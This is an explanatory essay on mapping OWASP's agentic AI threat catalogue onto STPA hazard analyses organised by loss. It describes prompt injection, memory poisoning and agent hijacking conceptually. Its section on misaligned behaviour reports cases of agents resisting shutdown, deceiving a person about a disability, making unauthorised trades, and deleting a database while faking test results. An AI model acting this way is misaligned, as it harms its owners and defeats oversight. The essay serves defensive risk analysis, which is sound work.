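# Mapping agentic AI threat catalogues to hazard analyses organised by loss

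## Two ways to list what can go wrong with an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and other software carries them out. Two professions list what can go wrong with such a program in different ways. Security specialists publish threat catalogues, which are numbered lists of the ways someone can attack or misuse a class of systems. Safety engineers perform hazard analyses, which start from the outcomes that people refuse to accept and work back to the conditions and decisions that could cause them. An organisation that runs agents may well have both. To connect them, it needs a crosswalk, which is a table that links the items in one to the items in the other. Whoever builds the crosswalk has to know what the catalogue and the analysis contain and how each was produced.

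A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding planning, memory and tool use, which OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists as core capabilities. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to process an expense claim. The model reads the request along with a description of the available tools, such as a document reader, a database query or an email account, and writes a call to one of them. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model treats the job as done. Some agents keep notes between sessions, and some hand parts of the job to other agents. The clerk's instructions and the contents of the invoice both reach the model as text, with no firm separation between them. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a document,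 and hope the model follows them. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

### The OWASP threat catalogue

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web applications. Its Agentic Security Initiative published "Agentic AI - Threats and Mitigations" in February 2025 and version 1.1 that December. John Sotiropoulos of the IT company Kainos and Ron F. Del Rosario of the software company SAP led the work. The acknowledgements list 39 contributors, many from companies that sell security products or build software, and seven reviewers, including staff of the US standards agency NIST and the Alan Turing Institute in London. The document is a practitioners' catalogue with many scenarios but no figures on how often any of them happens, and its numbering is not a ranking.

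The group worked from a diagram of a typical agent with its model, tools, memory and supporting services (a reference architecture), and a second diagram of several agents working together. It considered STRIDE and PASTA, two threat-modelling methods from conventional computer security, and MAESTRO, a newer one that works through the layers of an agent system, but used none of them because it decided that a fixed methodology can put newcomers off. The group also left out threats that are not specific to agents because other OWASP lists cover them, so a well-known danger may be missing from the catalogue.

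To find the entries that matter for a given system, the reader answers six questions:

1. Does the agent itself work out the steps towards its goals?
2. Does it rely on stored memory when it makes decisions?
3. Does it act through tools, system commands or external integrations?
4. Does the system depend on authentication to verify users, tools or services?
5. Does it need people to take part in order to work properly?
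6. Does it consist of several interacting agents?

Each "yes" leads to a group of threat entries. The last column of the table gives the question under which OWASP places each one.

| ID | Threat entry | In a few words | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Memory Poisoning | An attacker plants false data in the agent's short- or long-term memory | 2 |
| T2 | Tool Misuse | Deceptive input leads the agent to abuse tools it has permission to use | 3 |
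| T3 | Privilege Compromise | Weak permission management lets an attacker go beyond their rights | 3 |
| T4 | Resource Overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or outside services | 3 |
| T5 | Cascading Hallucination Attacks | Plausible false output spreads through memory, tools or other agents | 2 |
| T6 | Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | An attacker redirects the agent's plan or objective | 1 |
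| T7 | Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | The agent takes harmful or forbidden actions in pursuit of a goal | 1 |
| T8 | Repudiation & Untraceability | Logs are too thin to reconstruct what the agent did | 1 |
| T9 | Identity Spoofing & Impersonation | An attacker acts under the identity of an agent or a user | 4 |
| T10 | Overwhelming Human in the Loop | An attacker floods or confuses the people who review decisions | 5 |
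| T11 | Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | An attacker gets malicious code to run in the agent's environment (RCE is remote code execution) | 3 |
| T12 | Agent Communication Poisoning | An attacker puts false information into messages between agents | 6 |
| T13 | Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | A malicious or compromised agent works outside normal monitoring | 6 |
| T14 | Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | An attacker exploits delegation and trust between agents | 6 |
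| T15 | Human Manipulation | An attacker uses people's trust in the agent to mislead them | 5 |
| T16 | Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in the protocols that connect agents and tools | 3 |
| T17 | Supply Chain Compromise | A harmful or outdated component finds its way into the agent | 3 |

All six questions concern how the system is built and run, not what its owner could lose. They still work well as a filter. The owner of a single agent that keeps no memory can set aside T1, T5 and the three entries under question 6, though T16 still applies if the agent uses tools. The entries also differ in kind, since some, such as T8, describe a weakness and others describe an attack.

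OWASP illustrates the table's 17 entries with 66 short scenarios, two to six for each. Six "playbooks" list the countermeasures, sorted into prevention, response and monitoring. Three worked examples apply the entries to an office assistant with access to a user's email and files, a home security system, and an agent that handles expense claims.

OWASP also has a shorter list. With input from more than 100 specialists, OWASP (2025) released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with its own identifiers:

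- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack: an attacker swaps the agent's goal for their own
- ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent puts legitimate tools to harmful use
- ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse: the agent acts with more authority than it should have
- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a poisoned or fake outside component changes what the agent does
- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code
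- ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning: planted falsehoods steer the agent's later decisions
- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: an attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents
- ASI08, Cascading Failures: one error spreads from agent to agent and does more harm at each step
- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: people approve something harmful because they trust the agent too much
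- ASI10, Rogue Agents: a compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own

The two lists share leaders and much of their content. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes the ten entries in similar terms and presents the Top 10 as a guide to the most serious risks. He says the list builds on the group's earlier work and maps to the threat catalogue. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario give a real incident for each of six entries. They describe version 1.1 of the catalogue as a minor update that aligns it with the Top 10.

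Even so, a reader cannot match the entries in the two lists by comparing titles. Two incidents appear in both places under different headings. An attacker inserted a destructive instruction into the code repository of Amazon's programming assistant Q, and Amazon unknowingly shipped it. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. The threat catalogue lists both incidents under T17, Supply Chain Compromise. In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues give Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse (ASI02) and Replit as an example of a rogue agent (ASI10). Largely the same people classified these incidents in two ways within a single month, so anyone who maps either list to a third scheme should expect to make judgement calls. The 17-entry catalogue is the better starting point for such a mapping because its categories are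 narrower and it includes scenarios that help readers check their interpretation of each entry.

Neither list seems to have a newer edition. On 2 December 2026, OWASP's page for the Top 10 still offered the December 2025 edition. The evidence for the threat catalogue is weaker. In May 2026 its page showed no later edition, but the only date given was that of the first release, 17 February 2025, so the page is not a reliable record of updates. The text of version 1.1 also shows signs of revision. One passage says the group added no new supply chain threat because an older OWASP list already covers the supply chain, but the table a few pages later includes one, T17. It is therefore safer to cite a T-number with its version.

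### Hazard analysis by STPA

In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst follows a procedure to write a new list for each system, rather than starting from ready-made entries. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the method in a handbook for engineers new to it. STPA is based on the premise that accidents can happen even when no component has failed, because the parts of a system interact in a way that nobody foresaw. It therefore treats safety as a control problem. The analyst examines who or what gives commands, what information the commands are based on, and under which conditions they cause harm. The controller may be a person or software. When the handbook came out, most industrial applications had concerned safety, but Leveson and Thomas apply the same four steps to security and privacy.

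**Step 1 is to define the purpose of the analysis.** The analyst asks the stakeholders what they value and turns each answer into a loss. By the handbook's definition, a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders". This includes death, injury, pollution, leaks of sensitive information and "any other loss that is unacceptable to the stakeholders". The description of a loss should not name a component or a cause, so "brake failure" would not qualify, unlike "loss of life or injury to people".

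The analyst derives hazards from the losses. A hazard is "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss when it meets "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". The definition depends on the system boundary, the line between what the system's designers can control and its environment. For example, the designers of a nuclear plant have some control over a release of radioactive material, but none over the wind that carries it to a city. The release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. The analysis concentrates on the hazard because the designers can act on it.

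In one of the handbook's examples, about an airliner's brakes, one hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Three bracketed codes after the hazard stand for the losses it can lead to, which are injury or death, damage to the aircraft, and loss of customer satisfaction. The analyst traces every hazard to at least one loss, and later every unsafe command to at least one hazard. If an important unsafe command leads to no hazard on the list, Leveson and Thomas advise checking whether a hazard is missing. They also advise listing no more than seven to ten hazards, and splitting a hazard into narrower ones where that helps. One of the narrower hazards in the example is that the aircraft slows down too little on landing.

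In **step 2**, the analyst models the control structure by drawing the system as a set of control loops. Commands from one part to another, called control actions, run downwards, and feedback runs upwards. In the example, the flight crew arms Autobrake, an automatic braking function that commands the wheel brakes. Sensors report back how fast the wheels are turning and whether they carry the aircraft's weight.

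In **step 3**, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is one that, "in a particular context and worst-case environment, will lead to a hazard". Context matters because engineers would not have designed in a command that was unsafe in every context. For example, an aircraft needs to brake after touchdown but must not brake during a normal take-off. The analyst checks each control action against four forms that an unsafe control action can take.

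| Form | Example with the brake command |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command leads to a hazard | Autobrake, though armed, does not brake after landing |
| Giving the command leads to a hazard | Autobrake brakes during a normal take-off |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Autobrake starts to brake too long after touchdown |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed |

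Leveson and Thomas call these four forms provably complete, though they allow sub-cases, such as a brake command that applies too little force or applies force on only one side. The last form applies only to commands with a duration. If a system has separate start and stop commands, a premature stop counts as a stop command given too early.

**Step 4: identify loss scenarios.** In the handbook, a loss scenario describes "the causal factors that can lead to the unsafe control actions ...". The analyst looks for reasons why a controller would give an unsafe command or withhold a needed one, and why a correct command might not reach the brakes. In one scenario, an aircraft lands on a wet runway and its wheels skim over the water, turning too slowly for the system to register a landing. Autobrake continues to treat the aircraft as airborne and does not brake, even though no part has broken. For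 a security analysis, Leveson and Thomas keep the same hazard and loss but also ask how an adversary could have caused them, for instance by faking the wheel-speed signal or blocking the brake command.

Leveson reports in the handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older techniques found, and many more. She originated the method, and the passage gives no figures. The techniques she names, such as fault tree analysis, are also hazard analyses, so the comparisons don't show how STPA would fare against a threat catalogue or justify discarding one.

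### One event in both lists

One incident in OWASP's example of an expense-claims agent fits both schemes. An attacker submits a malformed invoice that passes as valid, and the agent responds by exporting customer records and emailing them to a domain the attacker controls. Nothing checks the message before it leaves because the organisation treats the email tool as trusted. OWASP lists this as T2, Tool Misuse, because the attacker tricked the agent into misusing tools it had permission to use. A security engineer can see where to work from the countermeasures listed with the entry, which include checking tool calls before they run, limiting how often the agent may use a tool, and logging every call.

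An STPA analyst would start from the loss, which is the disclosure of customers' private data. A suitable hazard would be that the system sends customer records to someone with no right to see them. The unsafe control action takes the second of the four forms, with the agent giving the command to send an email when the attachment holds customer records and the recipient is a stranger. The fraudulent invoice appears only in the fourth step, as one of several possible explanations. Another might be a wrong address in the company's own contact list, with no attacker involved. That scenario also belongs in the hazard analysis, but it falls outside T2 because OWASP's definition requires an attacker who manipulates the agent.

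If an organisation keeps the two lists apart, its security team may know that it has countermeasures for T2 but not which losses they prevent. STPA lets stakeholders rank their losses and apply that ranking to every hazard traced to them, so the safety team may put disclosure at the top of its list and still not know how attackers get data out. When the budget covers only some of the countermeasures, neither team can fully justify on its own which ones to fund.

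The crosswalk has to let one threat entry link to several hazards and one hazard to several threat entries, so pairing each entry with the loss that sounds most like it would not be enough. In OWASP's example of an office assistant, stolen data appears under T1, T2, T6, T7 and T17. T2 also covers a booking system that an attacker tricks into reserving 500 seats instead of one, which costs money but discloses no data. The crosswalk needs these links whichever list the analyst starts from, and that choice is itself disputed.

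## What a threat entry names

Before linking threat entries to hazards in a crosswalk, an analyst has to know what kind of thing each entry names. In STPA, a hazard describes a state of the whole system, but OWASP's numbered list of threats, T1 to T17, mixes different kinds of things. Memory Poisoning (T1) is a way of attacking an agent, while Resource Overload (T4) is an effect on the service the agent provides.

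### Five kinds of entry

For a crosswalk, it is more useful to group the entries by what must be true before each one applies than by how a system is built, as OWASP's six questions do. T1 applies as soon as an attacker has put false data into the agent's memory, even if the agent never uses it. Tool Misuse (T2) applies only once the agent has used a tool. Repudiation & Untraceability (T8) can apply as soon as a system goes live, without any attack, because inadequate logs are enough. This test sorts 12 of the 17 entries into five kinds.

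| What the entry names | Entries | The entry applies when... |
|---|---|---|
| A route of attack | T1 Memory Poisoning, T12 Agent Communication Poisoning, T17 Supply Chain Compromise | harmful data or a harmful component has entered the system |
| An unauthorised use of a capability | T2 Tool Misuse, T3 Privilege Compromise, T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | someone has turned a tool, a permission or a code runner to a use the owner never approved |
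| A missing safeguard | T8 Repudiation & Untraceability | nobody can reconstruct what the agent did |
| A behaviour of the agent | T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors, T13 Rogue Agents | an agent acts against its owner's purpose |
| An effect on people or service | T4 Resource Overload, T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop, T15 Human Manipulation | the service degrades, or a person decides badly |

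Readers can infer very little about an attack's outcome from its route. In the Amazon Q incident, the destructive instruction went out to thousands of developers but failed to run as the attacker intended. OWASP still lists the incident under T17, correctly, because the harmful component did get into the software.

The other five entries are borderline. Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse (T16) is closest to a route, although OWASP's definition also includes the unauthorised actions that follow. Identity Spoofing (T9) covers both stealing an identity, which is a route, and acting under it, which is an unauthorised use. The title of Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems (T14) gives the attacker and the target but not the method, and its scenarios range from forged approvals to denial of service. Cascading Hallucination Attacks (T5) looks like a behaviour of the agent, but in all four of its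 scenarios an attacker plants the falsehood. Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation (T6) is the hardest of the five to classify and is discussed again below.

Some of the 12 entries are harder to classify than the table makes them look. OWASP defines T8 as insufficient logging, but in two of its three worked examples an attacker deletes or alters the records, which could happen even to a system with excellent logs. (Whether T8 implies a loss is a separate question.) A rogue agent under T13 may be one that an attacker introduced, which makes it a route, or a legitimate agent that has been compromised.

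*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the catalogue's entries differ in kind. It describes a guardrail that checks an agent's inputs and outputs for risky content, one exchange at a time. The guardrail's risk categories cover 8 of the 17 entries. The items left out, across this catalogue and two other OWASP lists, include threats that arise between agents and matters of architecture and governance such as audit logging. We would expect this if some entries are events and others are standing conditions, because a filter can catch a malicious message but can't detect that nobody set up an audit log.

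*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, similarly divides attackers' goals into enablers, which give the attacker more leverage, and outcomes, which do the damage. T3 is usually an enabler. In one of OWASP's scenarios for it, an attacker uses an agent's access to move from the HR system into Finance, but the harm to the company comes from the data the attacker then takes out.

### Misaligned behaviour, with and without an attacker

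OWASP defines T7 in two ways in the same document. In the summary table, T7 arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". In the taxonomy a few pages later, the same behaviours occur "when attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities" or exploit an AI's tendency to get around constraints in pursuit of a goal.

The scenarios don't settle the matter. None of the five under the taxonomy's definition mentions an attacker:

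- A trading agent puts profit targets ahead of the rules and makes unauthorised trades.
- An agent changes its own availability targets so that nobody shuts it down.
- An agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) and claims to have a vision impairment.
- In a military simulation, a drone reportedly treats the operator's order to abort as an obstacle to its mission.
- An agent trades on inside information about a merger.

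Two of the three worked examples involve an attacker. The exception is the home security agent, which approves suspicious access requests because it puts the user's convenience first. In the expense-claims example, an attacker exploits the agent's targets for processing speed to get fraudulent claims through. The office-assistant example differs most from the summary table. Instructions hidden in material the assistant reads make it email data to an outsider while it gives the user the ordinary inbox summary they asked for, so any deception is the attacker's.

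*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) counts misaligned behaviour as a security threat if an adversary induced it, if someone implanted it deliberately, or if it is "exploitable as a security failure", and excludes general failures of alignment. This rule is reasonable for a survey of attacks, though its last condition leaves a lot to judgement. For example, a home security agent that lets in suspicious visitors is exploitable even if no burglar knows about the flaw yet.

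A crosswalk to hazards needs to include the cases without an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses in AI agents and similar systems. In 92 of them, nothing supplied by an adversary triggered the failure, and 87 of those 92 actually harmed someone. The registry depends on what people choose to publish, so these figures don't measure how often agents fail, but they do show that the attacker-free reading of T7 covers failures that have happened.

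The two readings also call for different defences. Screening incoming documents may stop the hidden instructions in the office-assistant example, but it won't stop a trading agent from breaking the rules to meet a target its owner set. An analyst only needs to record for each case whether there was an attacker and, if not, what led the agent to act as it did, and can do so without deciding which definition OWASP meant.

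### Agent hijacking under two entries

In agent hijacking, an agent takes in manipulated data and then does something its user never intended. OWASP includes it in the definition of T2 and, under T6, calls it a common approach to manipulating an agent's goals. The same event can therefore be labelled both T2 and T6.

The office-assistant example includes a case of T2 and a case of T6. In the T2 case, hidden instructions make the assistant search the user's data for sensitive information and send it to the attacker in a calendar invitation. In the T6 case, a user asks for a summary of their email, and instructions in the inbox make the assistant chain its tools together to send data out instead. Few readers would notice if the two labels were swapped. In another scenario in the taxonomy, an attacker uses prompt injection to change the agent's goal, and the agent then misuses a shell tool,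 which runs system commands, to execute a malicious command. OWASP puts this under T2, but the changed goal fits T6 and the malicious command fits T11.

This overlap can reasonably be defended by reading T6 as what happens to the agent's plan and T2 as what the agent then does. Both labels are then correct, since they mark successive stages of one event. But an analyst who links each label to the same hazard will seem to have found two separate threats.

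*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach. It draws 284 distinct attacks on agents from 98 sources and puts each into exactly one of eight classes according to its decisive mechanism. One class holds attacks that get an agent to treat data as instructions, and another holds attacks on how the agent selects goals, keeps track of a task or plans. OWASP's definition of T6 spans both, because it describes attackers who exploit the weak separation between data and instructions to alter the agent's planning.

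Even with rules for telling the classes apart, two coders working independently chose the same class for only 79% of the 159 attacks that could be compared. They agreed much less on which attacks to list. Of the 367 they identified between them, only 164 were on both lists. A third step resolved the differences, and 79% is respectable for work of this kind. The mismatch between the lists is more worrying for anyone building a crosswalk, because the coders often disagreed about what to count as one attack before they got to its class.

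Kumar and colleagues instead allowed several labels per record. They coded their incidents against OWASP's shorter Top 10, which covers 451 of the 487 records. Of these, 350 received more than one code, and the average was 2.14. Automatic rules supplied all the codes for 175 records and added codes to others, so the average partly reflects how readily the rules assigned codes. It also applies to the ASI codes rather than T1 to T17. But Kumar and colleagues note that the Top 10's categories overlap, and the two lists share so much that the longer one would probably give broadly similar results.

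### One entry, several outcomes

The reverse problem, where one label covers very different events, is worse for a crosswalk, and T6 is the clearest example. Two of the T6 scenarios in the table come from OWASP's taxonomy and two from the worked examples. The last column is inferred from each scenario because OWASP does not always state the damage.

| Scenario under T6 | What the agent does | What the owner could lose |
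|---|---|---|
| A malicious tool output contains hidden instructions | Follows them as part of its goal and sends out sensitive data | Confidential data |
| An attacker sets off endless self-analysis | Goes on analysing and takes no decisions in real time | The service, when someone needs it |
| An attacker convinces a home security agent that unlocking doors at night is valid | Unlocks the doors | Property, or the safety of the people inside |
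| An expense claim contains hidden instructions | Approves high-value payments without verification | Money |

In STPA's terms, the agent causes the data leak by giving a command it should have withheld, and the paralysis by withholding commands that the system needs. No single hazard covers both. The analyst could link T6 to every hazard its scenarios might lead to, but in most systems that would be nearly all of them, and the links would no longer help anyone make decisions.

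Baek and colleagues treat redirecting an agent's goal as a violation of goal integrity, and trapping an agent in endless self-analysis as a violation of availability. In OWASP's catalogue, the second attack would fit just as well under T4, Resource Overload, because the attacker is using up the system's resources.

Like T6, T1 and T2 each cover scenarios with different outcomes. Under T1, false data in memory leads a travel agent to book chartered flights for free in one scenario and a security system to ignore intrusions in another. T2 includes the 500 reserved seats, stolen customer records and a mass mailing of malicious documents.

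Broad entries also make it easy to overstate coverage. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares a set of test attacks with 25 categories from two OWASP lists, including T1 to T15 from the first version of the catalogue. It counts a category as represented if at least one test attack falls under it, and 11 of the 25 qualify. The paper notes that this does not mean every variant is covered. A crosswalk built on whole entries would encourage teams to count coverage the same way, but without that caveat. A team that filters hidden instructions out of documents could mark T6 as covered and still have nothing to stop an agent from getting stuck analysing itself.

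### The case for broad entries

OWASP promises an easy-to-follow reference for people who build and defend agents, including developers, architects, test engineers and security staff. These readers need to recognise a danger and find out what to do about it, and a broad entry often works better for that than a narrow one. Checking an agent's tool calls before they run is sensible whether the agent is about to reserve 500 seats or email customer records to a stranger, so splitting T2 by outcome would mostly repeat the same advice.

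OWASP could not have sorted the entries by loss without knowing whose system they would be applied to. It asks practitioners to choose a threat-modelling method that suits their own organisation, and so leaves the detailed analysis to them. It also presents the Top 10 as a "clear starting point".

The breadth has a measurable benefit. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scores 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats to agents. The work of OWASP's agentic initiative ranked first, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats. Much of that guidance is fairly general, though. OWASP's work also had the highest share of threats with direct and specific guidance, but that share was only 14.5%.

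Common labels are also useful in themselves. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write about giving the field a shared language, and they report that products from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft now refer to the threat catalogue or build it in. A security team that replaced T2 with its own categories would lose that shared language and the link to those products. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) maps 55 AI threats to types of insurance cover, and it keeps its long list for a similar reason. Several of the threats overlap from an insurer's point of view, but listing them separately lets underwriters trace each one back to the catalogues they refer to, those of OWASP and MITRE (an American non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI).

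These are good reasons to keep the entries as they are, but they don't make an entry suitable for linking to a hazard. Even when readers are choosing countermeasures, the broad labels sometimes cause them to miss a relevant one. An obvious safeguard against endless self-analysis, which falls under T6, is to suspend any process that uses more than its share of resources. OWASP recommends this in its playbook for threats to tools, but that playbook does not list T6 among the threats it covers. A reader who looks up T6 will instead find shorter advice about limiting the agent's reflection.

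### Mapping scenarios instead

The better unit for a crosswalk is a scenario, written for a particular system, with four parts:

- **Cause:** the attacker, or whatever else sets events going, such as a badly chosen target or a wrong record
- **Component:** the part of the system where the cause takes hold, such as the memory, a tool or the inbox
- **Agent action:** what the agent does or fails to do
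- **Context:** the circumstances that make the action harmful

In the calendar attack on the office assistant, the cause is an outsider who has hidden instructions in an email, and the component is the mail reader that passes the text to the model. The action is sending a calendar invitation. The context is that the invitation contains private data and goes to someone with no right to see it. Without that context the action would be acceptable, since sending invitations is part of the assistant's job.

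The same email could instead make the assistant overwrite customer records, as in OWASP's office-assistant example for T9. The cause and the component stay the same, but the company now has corrupted records rather than a leak, so the crosswalk needs a second row. Truong-Le and colleagues would not split the two cases on that ground, because they record the attacker's objective and the impact as additional fields and don't treat a difference in either as enough to make a separate attack. That is sensible for counting attack techniques, but a crosswalk to hazards has to separate cases that lead to different hazards, however similar the technique.

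Their review is a better guide on timing, because they record the point where an attacker inserts something separately from the condition that later activates it. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval in their collection, 31 take effect only when the agent retrieves or recalls the planted material, which may be several sessions later. The context in a scenario should therefore describe the moment when the agent acts, since a description of the moment of planting would show a false entry in a database without explaining why it matters.

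Baek and colleagues also describe threats by the part of the system affected, the boundary the attack crosses, the security property it violates and the type of agent that researchers have tested, with several labels allowed in each category. These labels give more detail than a single T-number, but they would not work as a crosswalk row. A scenario ties one cause to one action in one set of circumstances, whereas the labels summarise a whole family of threats, need not all occur in the same attack and do not record the order of events.

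Who takes the final step also matters. In one of OWASP's scenarios for T15, an attacker uses hidden text to make an office assistant show the wrong bank details for a supplier, and the user makes the transfer. If the assistant could make payments itself, the same text might lead it to send the money directly. The company would lose the same sum either way, but a second person checking new bank details might catch the first case and never see the second. Insurers have noticed this kind of difference. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* points out that two threats that look alike to a security specialist can come under separate types of policy, such as social engineering and cyber.

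OWASP's 66 scenarios are a good starting point, but few are complete. Most run to a sentence or two and have to leave out much of the context because it depends on the system. In the 500-seat scenario, a reader can't tell whether the booking is refundable or whether anyone has to confirm it. An agent stuck in self-analysis is dangerous if it is supposed to raise an alarm, but only a nuisance if it sorts old files. The analyst has to fill in such details, and will sometimes find that a scenario can't happen in the system being analysed.

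Each row should keep its T-number as a label, or several where several apply. The calendar attack would then have both T2 and T6, and the team could still look up the countermeasures for either. The drawbacks are a longer table and more arguments about where one scenario ends and the next begins, which is where Truong-Le's two coders differed most. A workable rule is to start a new row when a change in the action or context would lead to a different hazard, or when a change in the cause or component would call for a different countermeasure. Scenarios that differ only in wording, or in which document contained the hidden text, can share a row.

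## Where a threat entry belongs in a hazard analysis

An analyst can put a threat scenario in the list of losses and hazards at the start of a hazard analysis, the unsafe control actions in the middle, or the loss scenarios at the end. The engineers who adapted STPA to security leave attacks until the end. Some security researchers think this is too late, because analysts who start from a list of losses can only find attacks that lead to something on the list.

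### The argument for starting from losses

The argument for leaving attacks until the end has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A hazard describes a state of the whole system and names no component or cause.
2. Most threat entries name a component, a cause or both.
3. So most threat entries are not hazards.
4. STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, brings in deliberate acts only when the analyst writes loss scenarios.
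5. So threat entries belong among the loss scenarios.

Leveson and Thomas describe each hazard as a system, an unsafe condition and a link to one or more losses. Their method keeps causes out of hazards, so they give "operator is distracted" as a typical mistake. They warn that an analyst who names a component this early will easily overlook less obvious causes later.

The second premise holds for most of OWASP's catalogue. T1 refers to the agent's memory, T12 to the messages between agents, and T17 to a component that someone else supplied. T10 refers to the people who review the agent's decisions, who are also part of the system. T8 comes closest to being an exception, because the inability to reconstruct what the agent did is a condition of the whole system, and in a bank it might well count as a hazard.

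The fourth premise describes how STPA-Sec works. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) presented it as a way to shift attention from threats to the system structure that lets a threat do damage. The steps are much the same as in a safety analysis, and the analyst considers attackers only in the last one. The vocabulary can mislead, because STPA-Sec often uses "vulnerability" for what STPA calls a hazard, while most security specialists use it for a flaw in a particular component, which a hazard must not name.

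Some entries describe more than a cause, so the final conclusion is slightly too simple. Tool Misuse (T2), for instance, covers both a deception, which is a cause, and the agent's use of the tool, which becomes an unsafe control action once the analyst adds the context that makes it harmful. The five kinds of entry therefore belong in slightly different places in the hazard analysis.

| Kind of entry | Example | Place in the hazard analysis |
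|---|---|---|
| A route of attack | T1 Memory Poisoning | A cause in a loss scenario |
| An unauthorised use of a capability | T2 Tool Misuse | The misuse is an unsafe control action, and the deception behind it is a cause |
| A missing safeguard | T8 Repudiation & Untraceability | Usually a cause, in the form of missing feedback, but sometimes a hazard |
| A behaviour of the agent | T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | An unsafe control action whose cause the analyst still has to find |
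| An effect on people or service | T15 Human Manipulation, T4 Resource Overload | A cause: a misled person gives a harmful command, or an overloaded agent gives a needed one too late |

Even published analyses mix these levels. In *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*, Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022) applied three methods to a model of a ship's control systems. Their STPA-Sec hazards include "incorrect functioning of ship components", which covers almost any fault. One control action they examine is the engine controller's command to start the ballast pump, which changes the amount of water that keeps the ship balanced. They list a compromised controller and a congested communication channel among the unsafe versions of this command, but by the handbook's standard both are causes. The unsafe control action would be something like starting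 the pump when the ballast tank already holds enough water. Without that statement, a reader can see that an attack on the controller is bad but not which command would put the ship at risk.

Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff (2017), in *SAFE and Secure*, avoid this problem in a different hazard analysis method by separating an error's cause from its immediate effect on a component. The analyst records a message as late whether an attacker delayed it or a cable failed.

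### Memory poisoning rewritten as a hazard

It is easiest to see why the rule matters by breaking it. Take OWASP's travel agent, which books chartered flights for free because of false data in its memory. The loss is the money that the company spends on flights nobody has paid for. An analyst in a hurry might turn the threat entry directly into a hazard:

*The agent's memory contains false data that an attacker planted.*

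This hazard names a component and a cause, which creates a problem when the analyst inverts it to get a safety constraint, a condition the system must satisfy. The constraint would be that no attacker may plant false data in the memory. The company could satisfy it and still give flights away, because an employee might enter the wrong price, or instructions hidden in an email might cause the agent to skip the payment without changing its memory.

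The analyst could leave out the attacker:

*The agent's memory contains false data.*

The hazard now covers the employee's mistake as well, but it still names a component. It also fails the definition of a hazard, because a hazard has to lead to a loss under worst-case conditions *outside* the system. False data in memory costs the company money only if the agent retrieves it, the model relies on it, and the booking software accepts a price of zero. All of that happens inside the system boundary, where the designers could still prevent the loss.

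A third attempt works:

*The system confirms flights that nobody has paid for.*

The hazard is that the system has confirmed a flight without payment. This describes the state of the whole system, and the only outside condition needed for a loss is that the customer turns up to fly. The constraint is that the system must not confirm a flight without payment, whatever caused the error.

Memory poisoning is no longer part of the hazard, but the analyst considers it again when looking for causes. The unsafe control action is that the agent confirms a booking when no payment has arrived. In STPA, every controller acts on a process model, its beliefs about what it controls and the surroundings. Leveson and Thomas list a mismatch between those beliefs and reality as one cause of unsafe commands. An attacker can create such a mismatch deliberately through memory poisoning (T1), but an out-of-date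 price list can also create one by accident. The analyst can still recommend protecting the memory, and the analysis will show which loss this helps to prevent and what else could cause that loss.

### Many threats, fewer weaknesses

Supporters of STPA-Sec also argue on practical grounds that threats are numerous and keep changing, while the system states that let them do damage are fewer and change more slowly. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021), which builds on the work of Young and Leveson, argues that controlling one such state can reduce the risk from several threats. It compares this to reinforcing a castle's walls regardless of who the enemy is.

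For example, suppose an agent pays suppliers, and its owner allows payments only to bank details that an employee has confirmed with the supplier by telephone. That control would stop a payment redirected by hidden text in an invoice, a false entry in the agent's memory or a forged message from another agent. It would also stop a payment redirected by a method that no catalogue lists yet, so the owner doesn't need to predict every way a payment could be redirected.

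The part of this argument about numbers is weaker than it looks, since a hazard list is shorter than a threat catalogue mainly because its items are abstract. Reducing the catalogue to "someone deceives the agent" and "someone overloads it" would shorten it in the same way. The analyst has to restore the detail when writing loss scenarios, so the short list postpones much of the work.

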